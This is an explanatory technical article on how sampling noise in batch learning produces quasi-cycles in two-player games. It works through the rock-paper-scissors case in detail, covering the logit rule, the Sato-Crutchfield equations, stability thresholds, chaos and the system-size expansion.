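# Predicting cycles in stochastic game learning: system-size expansions and Fokker-Planck approximations

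## How two players learn from samples of each other's moves

In game theory, a learning model describes how people who repeatedly play the same game change their behaviour in response to earlier rounds. Many such models contain chance, because a player sees only a handful of the opponent's moves before adjusting, and so small a sample is a poor guide to what the opponent tends to do. The resulting errors can make two players swing between actions for as long as they play, even if they would settle into steady habits with perfect information. Researchers predict these swings with methods from statistical physics, mainly the system-size expansion, which treats a random process as a deterministic one plus a small noisy correction, and the Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how a probability distribution changes over time. *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (Galla, 2009) uses a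 system-size expansion to calculate the frequencies at which two learners oscillate.

### The game

The running example is rock-paper-scissors between two players, Alice and Bob. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. A win pays 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The payoff matrix lists what Alice gets for each pair of moves:

| Alice's move | Bob plays rock | Bob plays paper | Bob plays scissors |
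|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The entry $a_{kj}$ in row k and column j is the payoff to action k against action j. Bob's payoffs come from the same table, with him as the row player. In a repeated game, they play this game round after round.

A player who always picks the same action is easy to beat, and dropping just one of the three is also a mistake. An opponent can exploit a player who uses only rock and scissors, for example, by using only rock and paper (Zhou, 2016, *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*). So Alice should randomise over all three. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one per action, from which a player draws each move. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can raise their own expected payoff by changing only their own strategy.

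Suppose Bob plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $y_R$, $y_P$ and $y_S$. On average rock then earns Alice $y_S - y_P$, paper earns her $y_R - y_S$, and scissors $y_P - y_R$. If Bob's probabilities are all one third, each of these is zero and nothing Alice does can improve on zero. The same holds with the players swapped, so one third each, for both, is an equilibrium. It is also the only one. The three averages always add up to zero, so if Bob's probabilities are unequal then at least one average is positive and Alice can win in the long run. Bob would not stay with a losing strategy, because he can guarantee himself zero by playing one third each. (The matching case in Zhou's paper pays 2, 1 and 0. Adding one to every payoff does not change which action is better.)

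At this equilibrium, Bob plays each move one third of the time, so Alice earns zero whatever she does. She therefore has no particular reason to play each move one third of the time herself, and her strategy can drift. Zhou points out that what happens next depends on how Bob responds to the drift, which we can't work out without specifying how players update their choices.

### Attractions and the logit rule

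An attraction is a running score that a player keeps for each action. The term comes from *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (Camerer and Ho, 1999), which combines two older families of models. In reinforcement models, players credit an action only with payoffs they received from it. In belief models, players use past moves to estimate what the opponent will do, then work out which action does best against that. The paper connects the two with a single weight on the payoffs that unplayed actions would have earned. A weight of zero gives reinforcement learning, and a weight of one, with a suitable choice of the other parameters, gives belief learning.

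The model here sets this weight to one. After each round of rock-paper-scissors, Alice knows Bob's move, so she can look up the payoff each of her three actions would have earned and count all three in full. This is a simplification, because real players seem to give less weight to the payoffs of actions they didn't choose. When Camerer and Ho fitted their model to three sets of experimental data, they generally got a weight of around 0.5.

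Attractions determine behaviour through the logit rule. If Alice's attractions are $A_R$, $A_P$ and $A_S$, she plays action k with probability

$$x_k = \frac{e^{\beta A_k}}{e^{\beta A_R}+e^{\beta A_P}+e^{\beta A_S}}$$

The parameter β sets how sensitive Alice's choices are to her attractions. At β = 0 she ignores them and plays at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the action with the highest attraction. Only differences between attractions matter, since adding the same amount to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. At β = 0.1, an action whose attraction is one point higher than another's is about 10.5% more likely to be chosen.

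### Updating in batches

Alice and Bob do not have to update after every round. Suppose they play N rounds with fixed probabilities, look at the N moves the other made, and then adjust. N is the batch size. Number the batches by τ, and let $i_1,\dots,i_N$ be Alice's moves in a batch and $j_1,\dots,j_N$ Bob's. Alice's attractions A and Bob's attractions B then change as follows:

$$A_k(\tau+1) = (1-\lambda)A_k(\tau) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_{k,\,j_n(\tau)}$$

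$$B_k(\tau+1) = (1-\lambda)B_k(\tau) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_{k,\,i_n(\tau)}$$

Each player first reduces every attraction by a fraction λ, called the memory loss, and then adds the average payoff that the action would have earned against the opponent's N moves. An attraction is the sum of these averages over all batches so far when λ = 0, and depends only on the latest batch when λ = 1. When λ = 0.01, a batch loses half its influence after 69 updates.

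The preprint of *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (Galla, 2011) mistakenly uses each player's own moves in that player's batch update. Galla clearly means the opponent's moves, which appear in his rule for single rounds and in the batch rule of his 2009 paper. The notation also varies: Galla's 2009 paper uses Γ for β, and others use α for λ.

We can work through one update by hand with β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, values that Galla used for rock-paper-scissors in 2009. Suppose Alice's attractions are 1 for rock, 0 for paper and −1 for scissors, and Bob plays rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice in a batch of ten rounds. Rock would have tied five rounds, lost three and won two, for an average payoff of −0.1. Paper would have won five and lost two, averaging 0.3. Scissors would have lost five and won three, averaging −0.2.

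| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction before | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| After forgetting 1% | 0.99 | 0.00 | −0.99 |
| Average payoff against Bob's ten moves | −0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Attraction after | 0.89 | 0.30 | −1.19 |
| Probability before | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% |
| Probability after | 36.3% | 34.2% | 29.5% |

Bob does the same calculation with Alice's ten moves, and then the next batch begins. The changes are at most about one percentage point, which is typical for a β this low.

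For real people, N is probably close to one. Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2011), in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, call larger finite batches "mostly a theoretical vehicle", useful because they connect two cases that are hard to compare directly. *Learning to play public good games* (2011) describes batch size as a way to move between realistic frequent updating at N = 1 and a noise-free rule at N = ∞. An experiment with large batches is conceivable. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, mention "two-rooms experiments", an idea from earlier work, in which players sit at consoles and must enter several moves before they learn what the opponent did. But the assumption that nobody adjusts in the middle of a batch, which is harmless at N = 1, becomes less plausible as N grows. Memory also lasts for more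 rounds in larger batches, because λ applies once per update. At N = 1,000, the half-life of 69 updates is 69,000 rounds.

### Two kinds of randomness

Suppose that in the worked example Bob was playing each action with probability one third. Then the true average payoff of each of Alice's actions was zero, and her estimates of −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2 were entirely sampling error. Batches like this one, with ten moves split five, three and two in some order, are the most common result and occur about 26% of the time. The most even split possible, four, three and three, occurs 21% of the time.

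Galla's 2009 paper distinguishes the randomness of play from sampling error. Bob draws his moves from a mixed strategy, so his next move is uncertain even to someone who knows his attractions exactly, and larger batches don't reduce that uncertainty. Sampling error is the gap between the average payoffs Alice computes from her sample and those she would compute if she knew Bob's probabilities. Bob's random play causes this error, but larger batches reduce it because his moves affect Alice's attractions only through an average.

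Against an opponent who plays each move with probability 1/3, rock's payoff is 1, 0 or −1 with equal probability. The mean is zero and the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 2/3. Moves within a batch are independent draws, so the variance of the sum of N payoffs is 2N/3. Dividing the sum by N to get the average payoff divides the variance by N², which leaves 2/(3N). The typical error in the average is the square root of this, or about $0.82/\sqrt{N}$. For a batch of one, the error is 0.82, nearly as large as the payoff for a win. For ten it is 0.26, for a hundred 0.08 and for a thousand 0.026. Because the error shrinks with the square root of N, Alice needs four times as many rounds to halve it.

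The constant 0.82 is specific to this game and this opponent. If Bob always played rock, every sample would match his strategy exactly, so there would be no sampling error at any batch size. The $1/\sqrt{N}$ scaling is general, so batch size can play the role that population size plays in biology, where fluctuations from chance births and deaths shrink in the same way.

### Why random kicks produce cycles

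If chance in one batch leads Alice to favour rock, Bob's next samples contain extra rock, so his attraction to paper rises and he plays more of it. Scissors then becomes more attractive to Alice, and once she shifts to it, rock becomes more attractive to Bob. Each player is responding to the other's recent moves. Both also forget, which pulls all attractions back towards zero and play back towards one third for each move. If forgetting is strong enough compared with these responses, the disturbance shrinks with each loop. Physicists call this path a damped spiral, and without further noise it would end at rest.

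Sampling error never stops, however, and each new batch of moves adds another disturbance. Yule (1927), in *On a Method of Investigating Periodicities in Disturbed Series*, illustrated the effect of repeated disturbances with a pendulum whose swings are recorded automatically while boys pelt it with peas, sometimes from one side and sometimes from the other. He wrote that the graph "will remain surprisingly smooth", with swings that vary continually in size and timing. He contrasted this with errors of reading, which roughen the record but don't affect the pendulum. Alice's sampling errors act like the peas because they enter her attractions, stay there until she forgets them, and meanwhile change how she and Bob play.

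*Propagation Problems and Impulse Problems in Dynamic Economics* (Frisch, 1933) uses a pendulum to explain why the kicks don't just cancel out. Hitting a moving pendulum has the same effect as leaving it alone, starting a second pendulum from rest with the same hit, and adding the two positions together. So a pendulum that is hit constantly behaves like the sum of many pendulums, each started at a different moment with a different push. They all have the same period, so their sum also swings with that period, whatever their timing. The oldest swings fade as new ones start, so the total keeps changing in size and timing but does not die away. It changes smoothly because nearly all the contributions are the same from one moment to the next.

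Frisch credited the idea to Knut Wicksell, who compared the economy to a wooden rocking-horse hit with a club. The horse moves quite differently from the club. In Frisch's account, the structure of the swinging system determines how long the cycles are and how quickly they fade, while the shocks mainly determine how big they are. For Alice and Bob, the structure is the payoff matrix together with β and λ, and the batch size controls the shocks. The structure also affects the size of the cycles. When swings fade slowly, more past shocks still have an effect at any time, so the same noise produces larger cycles.

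An oscillation of this sort is now called a quasi-cycle. *Beyond Diagonal Noise* (2026), a paper on predator-prey models, uses the term for random oscillations that noise sustains around a stable equilibrium, and credits the theory to McKane and Newman's *Predator-prey cycles from resonant amplification of demographic stochasticity* (2005). They showed that a simple population of predators and prey can cycle persistently even though the corresponding equations without noise settle down. They noted that the noise doesn't have to be tuned to the right frequency, as a push on an ordinary oscillator does, because it contains all frequencies and the system responds most to the one near its own. A quasi-cycle stops if the noise is removed, unlike a limit cycle, which is a closed orbit that the noise-free dynamics follows by itself.

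Galla found quasi-cycles in simulations of the rock-paper-scissors model above. The quasi-cycles don't seem to depend on the model's details. *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (2011) reports them for a different learning rule, both in rock-paper-scissors and in matching pennies, a two-action game in which one player wins if the moves match and the other wins if they differ.

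### Why not just simulate?

Simulating Alice and Bob takes a few lines of code, but a formula is still useful, partly because quasi-cycles are awkward to measure in simulations. Averaging many runs is the natural way to reduce noise, but it also cancels the cycles, which are out of step from run to run. When McKane and Newman averaged 500 runs of their model, the result was almost indistinguishable from the noise-free solution, which has no lasting cycles. One has to average the power spectrum instead, which gives the strength of the fluctuations at each frequency and shows a cycle as a peak away from zero frequency.

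Long records help, but they need to be very long. Yule built an artificial series with a true period of 10 steps, using dice for the disturbances. Individual waves lasted from 8.57 to 11.29 steps. The first 15 averaged 10.185 steps, the next 15 averaged 9.850, and all 30 averaged 10.026. Thirty such waves take about 300 steps, which is as many rounds as students played in a rock-paper-scissors experiment that Zhou reviews. Simulations can easily run for much longer, but experiments with people may not be able to. For those experiments, a theory that predicts the period from β, λ and the payoffs gives the experimenter a specific period to look for.

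The other reason is that a simulation gives the answer for only one choice of β, λ and N, so finding out how the period changes with memory loss means running it again for each value. A simulation also doesn't establish what causes the cycles, because at small batch sizes a noisy limit cycle and a quasi-cycle can look much the same on a plot. Telling them apart requires knowing what the same two players would do with no sampling error.

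## What learning does when samples are infinitely large

Sampling error disappears when the batch size N is infinite. The average payoff that an action would have earned against Bob's moves then equals its expected payoff against Bob's probabilities, so Alice's attractions follow a rule with no chance in it:

$$A_k(\tau+1) = (1-\lambda)A_k(\tau) + \sum_j a_{kj}\,y_j(\tau)$$

Bob's rule is the same with Alice's probabilities in place of his.

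We can eliminate the attractions and write the rule for the probabilities alone. Under the logit rule, $x_k$ is proportional to $e^{\beta A_k}$, so $e^{\beta(1-\lambda)A_k}$ is proportional to $x_k^{1-\lambda}$. Putting the updated attraction into the logit rule therefore gives

$$x_k(\tau+1) = \frac{x_k(\tau)^{1-\lambda}\,e^{\beta\sum_j a_{kj}y_j(\tau)}}{\sum_l x_l(\tau)^{1-\lambda}\,e^{\beta\sum_j a_{lj}y_j(\tau)}}$$

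and likewise for Bob. This is the deterministic map (a map, in this sense, is a rule that takes the current state to the next one in a single step). The power $1-\lambda$ makes the probabilities slightly more equal, which is the effect of forgetting, and the exponential shifts them towards actions that do well against Bob. In the earlier example, a misleading batch of ten moves raised Alice's probability of paper from 33.2% to 34.2%. If Bob plays each move one third of the time and the batch is infinite, paper stays at 33.2% and the other two move towards one third by about 0.03 percentage points.

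### The Sato-Crutchfield equations

When β and λ are small, each update changes the probabilities very little, and a differential equation can replace the map. The derivation here follows Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*. Taking logarithms of the map gives

$$\ln x_k(\tau+1) - \ln x_k(\tau) = \beta\sum_j a_{kj}y_j - \lambda\ln x_k - \ln Z$$

where Z is the denominator. Let β go to zero with the ratio λ/β held fixed. The left side becomes the time derivative of $\ln x_k$, which is $\dot x_k/x_k$. The probabilities must keep adding up to one, so the changes $\dot x_k$ must add up to zero, and this condition determines ln Z. The result is

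$$\frac{\dot x_k}{x_k} = \beta\Big(\sum_j a_{kj}y_j - \sum_{l,j}x_l a_{lj}y_j\Big) - \lambda\Big(\ln x_k - \sum_l x_l\ln x_l\Big)$$

with a matching equation for Bob. These are the Sato-Crutchfield equations, from Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*.

The first bracket is the payoff of action k minus Alice's average payoff. On its own it gives the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which a type spreads at a rate equal to its advantage over the average. The second bracket comes from memory loss. It compares $-\ln x_k$ with its average over Alice's strategy, $-\sum_l x_l\ln x_l$, which is the strategy's entropy and measures how evenly it spreads over the actions. Memory loss therefore raises the probability of rare actions, which have a high $-\ln x_k$, and lowers that of common ones.

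Measuring time in units of 1/β leaves λ/β as the only parameter in the equation. So in continuous time, this ratio determines everything except the speed of the dynamics.

### Fixed points

A fixed point is a pair of strategies that an update leaves unchanged. Setting $x_k(\tau+1)=x_k(\tau)$ in the logarithm of the map gives $\lambda\ln x_k = \beta\sum_j a_{kj}y_j - \ln Z$, or

$$x_k^* = \frac{e^{(\beta/\lambda)\sum_j a_{kj}y_j^*}}{\sum_l e^{(\beta/\lambda)\sum_j a_{lj}y_j^*}}$$

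The fixed-point condition depends on λ and β only through the ratio λ/β, and setting $\dot x_k=0$ in the Sato-Crutchfield equations gives the same condition. The two descriptions therefore have the same fixed points, as long as every action has positive probability.

In rock-paper-scissors, playing each action with probability one third satisfies the condition at any value of λ/β, because every action then earns zero. In most games, forgetting moves the fixed point away from the Nash equilibrium. Galla's 2009 paper gives the prisoner's dilemma as an example. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. If each player cooperates with probability p, defecting earns 1 + p more than cooperating, so the fixed point satisfies $\ln\frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}(1+p)$.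 Solving this numerically gives about 10% cooperation at λ/β = 0.5 and 23% at λ/β = 1.

### Stability in rock-paper-scissors

Whether players actually reach a fixed point depends on what happens to small displacements from it. For rock-paper-scissors, write Alice's probabilities as $\tfrac13+u_k$ and Bob's as $\tfrac13+v_k$, where the u's and the v's each add up to zero. For small displacements, $\ln x_k$ is approximately $-\ln 3+3u_k$. Putting this into the logarithm of the map and dividing by 3 gives

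$$u(\tau+1) = (1-\lambda)\,u(\tau) + \tfrac{\beta}{3}P\,v(\tau), \qquad v(\tau+1) = (1-\lambda)\,v(\tau) + \tfrac{\beta}{3}P\,u(\tau)$$

where P is the payoff matrix. (The normalising term drops out because each column of P adds up to zero.) The Jacobian J is the matrix that takes the displacements (u, v) to their values one update later:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}(1-\lambda)I & \tfrac{\beta}{3}P\\[2pt] \tfrac{\beta}{3}P & (1-\lambda)I\end{pmatrix}$$

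where I is the identity matrix.

To see what J does, suppose Bob plays rock slightly too often and scissors slightly too rarely, both by δ. His displacement is (δ, 0, −δ), and multiplying it by P gives Alice's payoffs, (−δ, 2δ, −δ). This vector is perpendicular to Bob's displacement and √3 times as long. P has the same effect on any displacement whose entries sum to zero, because applying it twice multiplies the displacement by −3. It therefore acts on these displacements as a quarter turn and a stretch by √3.

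Now let both players have the same displacement. An update keeps a fraction 1 − λ of it and adds a piece at right angles whose length is $\tfrac{\beta}{3}\sqrt3=\beta/\sqrt3$ times the original. Complex numbers describe this kind of motion compactly, with the real part for the piece that keeps its direction and the imaginary part for the piece at right angles. The eigenvalues of J, the factors by which it multiplies its basic patterns of displacement, are

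$$(1-\lambda) \pm \frac{i\beta}{\sqrt3}$$

in agreement with Galla's result. Each occurs twice, once for the players' shared displacement and once for the difference between them. A complex eigenvalue means that the displacement rotates as it grows or shrinks. By Pythagoras' theorem its length changes by a factor of $\sqrt{(1-\lambda)^2+\beta^2/3}$ per update.

The fixed point is stable if this factor is below one. The stability threshold is therefore

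$$\lambda_c = 1-\sqrt{1-\beta^2/3}$$

and players converge from nearby strategies only if λ is above it. At β = 0.1 the threshold is 0.00167, which corresponds to a memory half-life of 415 updates. For small β it is close to β²/6, so doubling the response sensitivity means players must forget about four times as fast. Above β = √3 no amount of forgetting is enough. Even players who remember only the latest batch react so strongly to it that they overshoot.

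A fixed point that loses stability through a pair of complex eigenvalues undergoes a Hopf bifurcation (also called Neimark-Sacker for maps). In the supercritical case, a small limit cycle appears around the fixed point just past the threshold and grows as the parameter moves further beyond it. In rock-paper-scissors, two identical pairs of eigenvalues cross the stability boundary together, so the textbook result applies directly only if Alice and Bob start with the same strategy and therefore stay in step.

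### Steps and continuous time

In the continuous-time equations, by contrast, the same fixed point is stable for every λ above zero. Its eigenvalues there are $-\lambda\pm i\beta/\sqrt3$, and the real part, which is now a growth rate, is negative. The table shows the size of a small displacement after one full turn around the fixed point, relative to its initial size, at β = 0.1. A turn takes about 108 or 109 updates in every row.

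| Memory loss λ | Continuous time | Map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 0.00167 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

The discrepancy arises because the map moves the players in discrete steps. With λ = 0, the continuous-time equations move them along a circle around the fixed point. Each step of the map instead follows a straight line tangent to the circle, so it ends outside the circle. The excess is tiny in any one update (0.17% here), but it accumulates unless forgetting cancels it.

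This isn't limited to small displacements. Galla's 2009 paper measures distance from the centre with $H=-\ln(x_Rx_Px_S)-3\ln3$, which is zero when all probabilities are one third and grows without limit as any of them approaches zero. Suppose both players start with the same strategy. In continuous time, adding the equations for the three actions gives

$$\dot H = -\lambda\sum_k(3x_k-1)\ln(3x_k)$$

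At λ = 0, H never changes, so each trajectory is a closed orbit that keeps its starting distance. For λ above zero, H falls until it reaches zero, because the two factors in each term of the sum always have the same sign. For the map at λ = 0, adding the logarithms gives

$$H(\tau+1) = H(\tau)+3\ln\sum_k x_k e^{\beta p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the payoff of action k. An average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, and the average payoff here is zero, so the sum is at least one. H therefore rises at every update unless the players start exactly at the centre. If Alice and Bob start with different strategies, the same conclusions hold for the total of their two H values, since one player's gain is the other's loss. Galla saw the same steady rise in a numerical run at β = 0.1, with the players eventually spending most of their time near the edges, where at least one action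 is very rare.

Where the map and the continuous-time equations disagree, the map should take precedence, because players who update in batches move in steps. The continuous-time equations add a further approximation to that of an infinite batch. The difference matters most at high β. At λ/β = 0.1, for instance, the rock-paper-scissors fixed point is stable in continuous time at any β, but the threshold formula predicts that it is unstable in the map once β exceeds 0.58.

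Galla's 2011 paper reports a similar change in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players choose between always cooperating, always defecting and copying the opponent's previous move. With λ/β again fixed at 0.1, the map spirals into a fixed point when β is small. At larger β the fixed point loses stability and a cycle forms around it, growing into a large triangle by β = 6. The continuous-time equations for this game also have limit cycles at other values of λ/β, so discrete steps aren't the only source of deterministic cycles.

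### Chaos

Deterministic learning can also be irregular. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) changed the payoffs for ties in rock-paper-scissors, so that one player gains ε and the other loses ε. The game is still zero-sum, and playing each action a third of the time is still the equilibrium. They solved the continuous-time equations without memory loss and measured Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which nearby trajectories separate. A positive exponent indicates chaos, meaning that tiny differences in the starting strategies grow exponentially. Of the five starting points they tabulated for each ε, none was chaotic at ε = 0, three were at 0.25, and four were at 0.5. The largest exponent was 0.062, while numerical errors in the regular case were around 0.001.

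This is Hamiltonian chaos, the type that occurs in planetary motion. There is no attractor, and regular and chaotic orbits lie arbitrarily close together, so which kind the players follow depends on where they start. Both players still earn their equilibrium payoffs on average over time, although with larger swings. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025) contrasts this with chaos caused by fixed step sizes, where trajectories don't return close to where they started and players can do worse than equilibrium even on average.

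Memory loss makes volumes shrink. Sato and Crutchfield showed that for two players with three actions each and the same λ, a small cloud of starting strategies, measured in logarithms of probability ratios, loses volume at a rate of 4λ wherever it is. This makes attractors possible, but the players need not settle down, because a cloud can stretch in one direction while losing volume. In games that are not zero-sum, with λ = 0.01 and a tie worth 0.5 to one player, Sato and Crutchfield found a limit cycle when the tie was worth 0.025 to the other player and a chaotic attractor when it was worth −0.365.

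This behaviour seems to be more common in more complicated games. Galla and Farmer iterated the deterministic map for games with 50 actions per player and random payoffs. Players tended to converge when the game was close to zero-sum and memory was short, while long memory and unrelated payoffs tended to produce limit cycles or chaos. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) found that, for games with many actions, the range of parameters where learning converges shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. All of this irregularity can occur without sampling error, so irregular play alone is poor evidence of noise.

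### Q-learning and games with changing states

Computer scientists use the same limit to study Q-learning, an algorithm that continually estimates the long-run reward from each action in each state of its environment. In a game with a single state, the infinite-batch version is close to Alice's rule. The learner replaces a fraction λ of its old estimate with new evidence, so payoffs are multiplied by λ, and the map is the one above with λβ in place of β. Fixed points depend on β alone. For rock-paper-scissors, the stability condition becomes $\lambda<2/(1+\beta^2/3)$. A higher λ is now destabilising because it makes the learner react more strongly as well as forget faster.

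Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2018), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, extended the limit to games in which the players' actions change the state, which in turn changes the payoffs. In their example, a two-state version of matching pennies, the players swap roles whenever the state changes. At β = 5, with learners who cared little about future rewards, Q-learning settled at equal probabilities when λ was 0.02 and entered a cycle when it was 0.8. Overshooting probably caused the cycle, since the rock-paper-scissors condition gives a threshold of λ = 0.21 at the same β. Actor-critic learning, a related algorithm, has no forgetting term in this limit, and its strategies appeared to move chaotically at the lower learning rate.

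Adding a reward for exploration makes learners forget again. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives continuous-time equations for actor-critic learners with such a reward and shows that its strength acts as a rate of memory loss. The reward lowers the real part of every eigenvalue by the same amount, as λ does in rock-paper-scissors. When learners weighted future rewards heavily, two-state matching pennies was chaotic without exploration, but all ten trajectories tested at an exploration strength of 0.1 converged.

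Deterministic limits can also give simple conditions for cooperation. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies two Q-learners that can each benefit the other at a cost $c$ to themselves. The benefit is $b_A$ in a good state and $b_B$ in a degraded one, and any defection leads to the degraded state. Cooperating in both states is stable if the discount factor, the weight on next round's rewards relative to this round's, exceeds $c/(b_A-b_B)$. With a cost of 1 and benefits of 3 and 1, the discount factor must exceed one half.

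The infinite-batch limit misdescribes ordinary Q-learning, which updates after every round. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the value of the action it just played, so it seldom updates the values of rare actions, whereas a learner with an infinite batch plays every action and updates all their values. According to Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, the limit matches simulations at batch sizes of about 1,000 to 10,000 but not at smaller ones. Their own deterministic model accounts for how often each action's value is updated. In the prisoner's dilemma, this model produces long spells of cooperation that eventually end, and a limit cycle that appears through a supercritical Neimark-Sacker bifurcation as the discount factor rises.

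Alice and Bob avoid this problem because they revise all three attractions whatever they play. So, given their current probabilities, the deterministic update is exactly the average of the random one at any batch size. This alone doesn't guarantee that whole trajectories stay close to the map, a question that the proofs discussed later address. In Galla's 2011 simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the average of 100 runs with batches of ten followed the map closely.

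### No lasting cycle around a stable fixed point

The map has no lasting cycle near a stable fixed point. In rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, a small displacement shrinks to 41% of its size with each turn around the fixed point, and about 1% is left after five turns. Yet Galla's simulated players, with the same β and λ and a batch size of N = 10, kept oscillating. The eigenvalues suggest a period of around 108 updates for these oscillations but don't give their amplitude, because N has dropped out of the equations.

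## The expansion in the inverse batch size, with rock-paper-scissors worked through

To bring N back into the equations, Galla treated the sampling error in each batch as a small random term proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ and kept only its first-order effects. This linear noise approximation is the first correction in the system-size expansion, which the physicist N. G. van Kampen devised for large populations. Galla used the batch size in place of the population size. Galla's 2009 paper states the main equations, and Galla's 2011 paper on the repeated prisoner's dilemma derives them in full.

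### Sampling error as noise

After each batch, Alice adds to every attraction the average payoff that the action would have earned against Bob's N moves. The expected value of this average is $\mu_k=\sum_j a_{kj}y_j$, and whatever is left over is sampling error:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_{k,\,j_n} = \mu_k + \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\,\xi_k$$

The factor $1/\sqrt N$ is there so that $\xi_k$ has the same typical size at every batch size. Bob draws his moves independently, so the covariance of the errors for two actions k and l is

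$$\langle \xi_k\xi_l\rangle = \sum_j y_j\,(a_{kj}-\mu_k)(a_{lj}-\mu_l)$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over all the samples that Bob could produce. The central limit theorem adds that for large N the errors follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Errors in different batches are independent.

If Bob plays each move one third of the time, every $\mu_k$ is zero. The formula then gives a variance of 2/3 for each action, as before, and a covariance of −1/3 for each pair of actions. The covariance is negative because a sample that makes one action look better than it is tends to make the others look worse. For example, if Bob happens to play scissors in more than a third of the sample, Alice overrates rock and underrates paper.

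The covariance formula is exact at any batch size, and the variances and spectra derived below depend only on covariances. The Gaussian assumption, justified by the central limit theorem, is therefore needed only for the shape of the distribution. The same type of calculation still applies in *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics*, where players update after every round, so the error in each observation takes just two values.

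Bob's errors, $\eta_k$, have the same form with Alice's probabilities in place of his. They are independent of Alice's errors because the two players draw their moves separately. This independence holds only in two-player games. With three players, Alice and Bob both observe Carol, so an unusual run of moves by Carol misleads them both. *Learning to play public good games* includes these correlations in a version of the expansion for larger groups.

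### Collecting terms by size

With the error included, the map becomes

$$x_k(\tau+1) = \frac{x_k(\tau)^{1-\lambda}\,e^{\beta(\mu_k+\xi_k/\sqrt N)}}{\sum_l x_l(\tau)^{1-\lambda}\,e^{\beta(\mu_l+\xi_l/\sqrt N)}}$$

and similarly for Bob. Put the six probabilities, three for each player, into one vector z, and let z* be the fixed point. The noise has size $1/\sqrt N$, so we can expect the displacements it causes to have that size too, and write

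$$z(\tau) = z^* + \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\,\zeta(\tau)$$

Now substitute this on both sides of the map and expand in powers of $1/\sqrt N$. The terms without any N say that the deterministic map leaves z* unchanged, which is true by definition. The terms proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ give

$$\zeta(\tau+1) = J\,\zeta(\tau) + \varphi(\tau)$$

Here J is the Jacobian from the stability analysis, and φ is the effect of the sampling errors on the probabilities. Differentiating the logit rule gives Alice's part of it:

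$$\varphi_k = \beta\,x_k^*\Big(\xi_k - \sum_l x_l^*\,\xi_l\Big)$$

The subtraction is there because only differences between attractions matter. Because of the factor $x_k^*$, a given error changes the probability of a rare action less than that of a common one.

We drop all terms of order 1/N and smaller. One of them arises because the sampling error depends on the opponent's current strategy, which fluctuates. The fluctuation changes the covariance of ξ by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$, and ξ already carries a factor of $1/\sqrt N$, so the combined effect is of order 1/N. To this order, we can therefore calculate the noise covariance once, at the fixed point. We call this matrix D, with entries $D_{ab}=\langle\varphi_a\varphi_b\rangle$.

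In rock-paper-scissors the three errors add up to zero and each $x_k^*$ is 1/3, so $\varphi_k=\beta\xi_k/3$. The entries of D for a single player are $\beta^2/9$ times the covariances above, which gives $2\beta^2/27$ for each action and $-\beta^2/27$ for each pair of different actions. The entries between Alice's actions and Bob's are zero.

At β = 0.1, one batch typically shifts the probability of an action by $0.027/\sqrt N$, or 0.9 percentage points for a batch of ten. In the earlier batch of five rocks, three papers and two scissors, Alice's errors were −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. Multiplying these by β/3 gives shifts of −0.33, 1.00 and −0.67 percentage points. The one-point gain for paper matches the worked example.

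Setting the off-diagonal entries of D to zero would let the probabilities drift away from a total of one and would understate by a third the variance of the fluctuations that preserve the total. *Beyond Diagonal Noise* notes that the height of the predicted spectral peaks in predator-prey models also depends on the noise covariance matrix at equilibrium.

### What remains of each error

Applying the equation for ζ repeatedly gives

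$$\zeta(\tau) = \varphi(\tau-1) + J\varphi(\tau-2) + J^2\varphi(\tau-3) + \cdots$$

This is Frisch's pendulum argument written as algebra. The current displacement is the sum of what remains of every past error, and J determines the size and direction of each contribution.

For rock-paper-scissors, write the eigenvalues of J as $re^{\pm i\theta}$, where r is the modulus (the distance from zero in the complex plane) and θ is the angle. Then

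$$r = \sqrt{(1-\lambda)^2+\beta^2/3}, \qquad \tan\theta = \frac{\beta/\sqrt3}{1-\lambda}$$

At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, r is 0.9917 and θ is 0.0583 radians, so a full turn takes 2π/θ = 107.9 updates.

Suppose a single sampling error raises Alice's probability of rock by one unit and lowers paper and scissors by half a unit each, while Bob stays at one third each. With no further errors, the players would then move as follows:

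| Updates since the error | Change in Alice's rock | Change in Bob's paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 27 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 54 | −0.64 | 0.00 |
| 81 | 0.00 | −0.44 |
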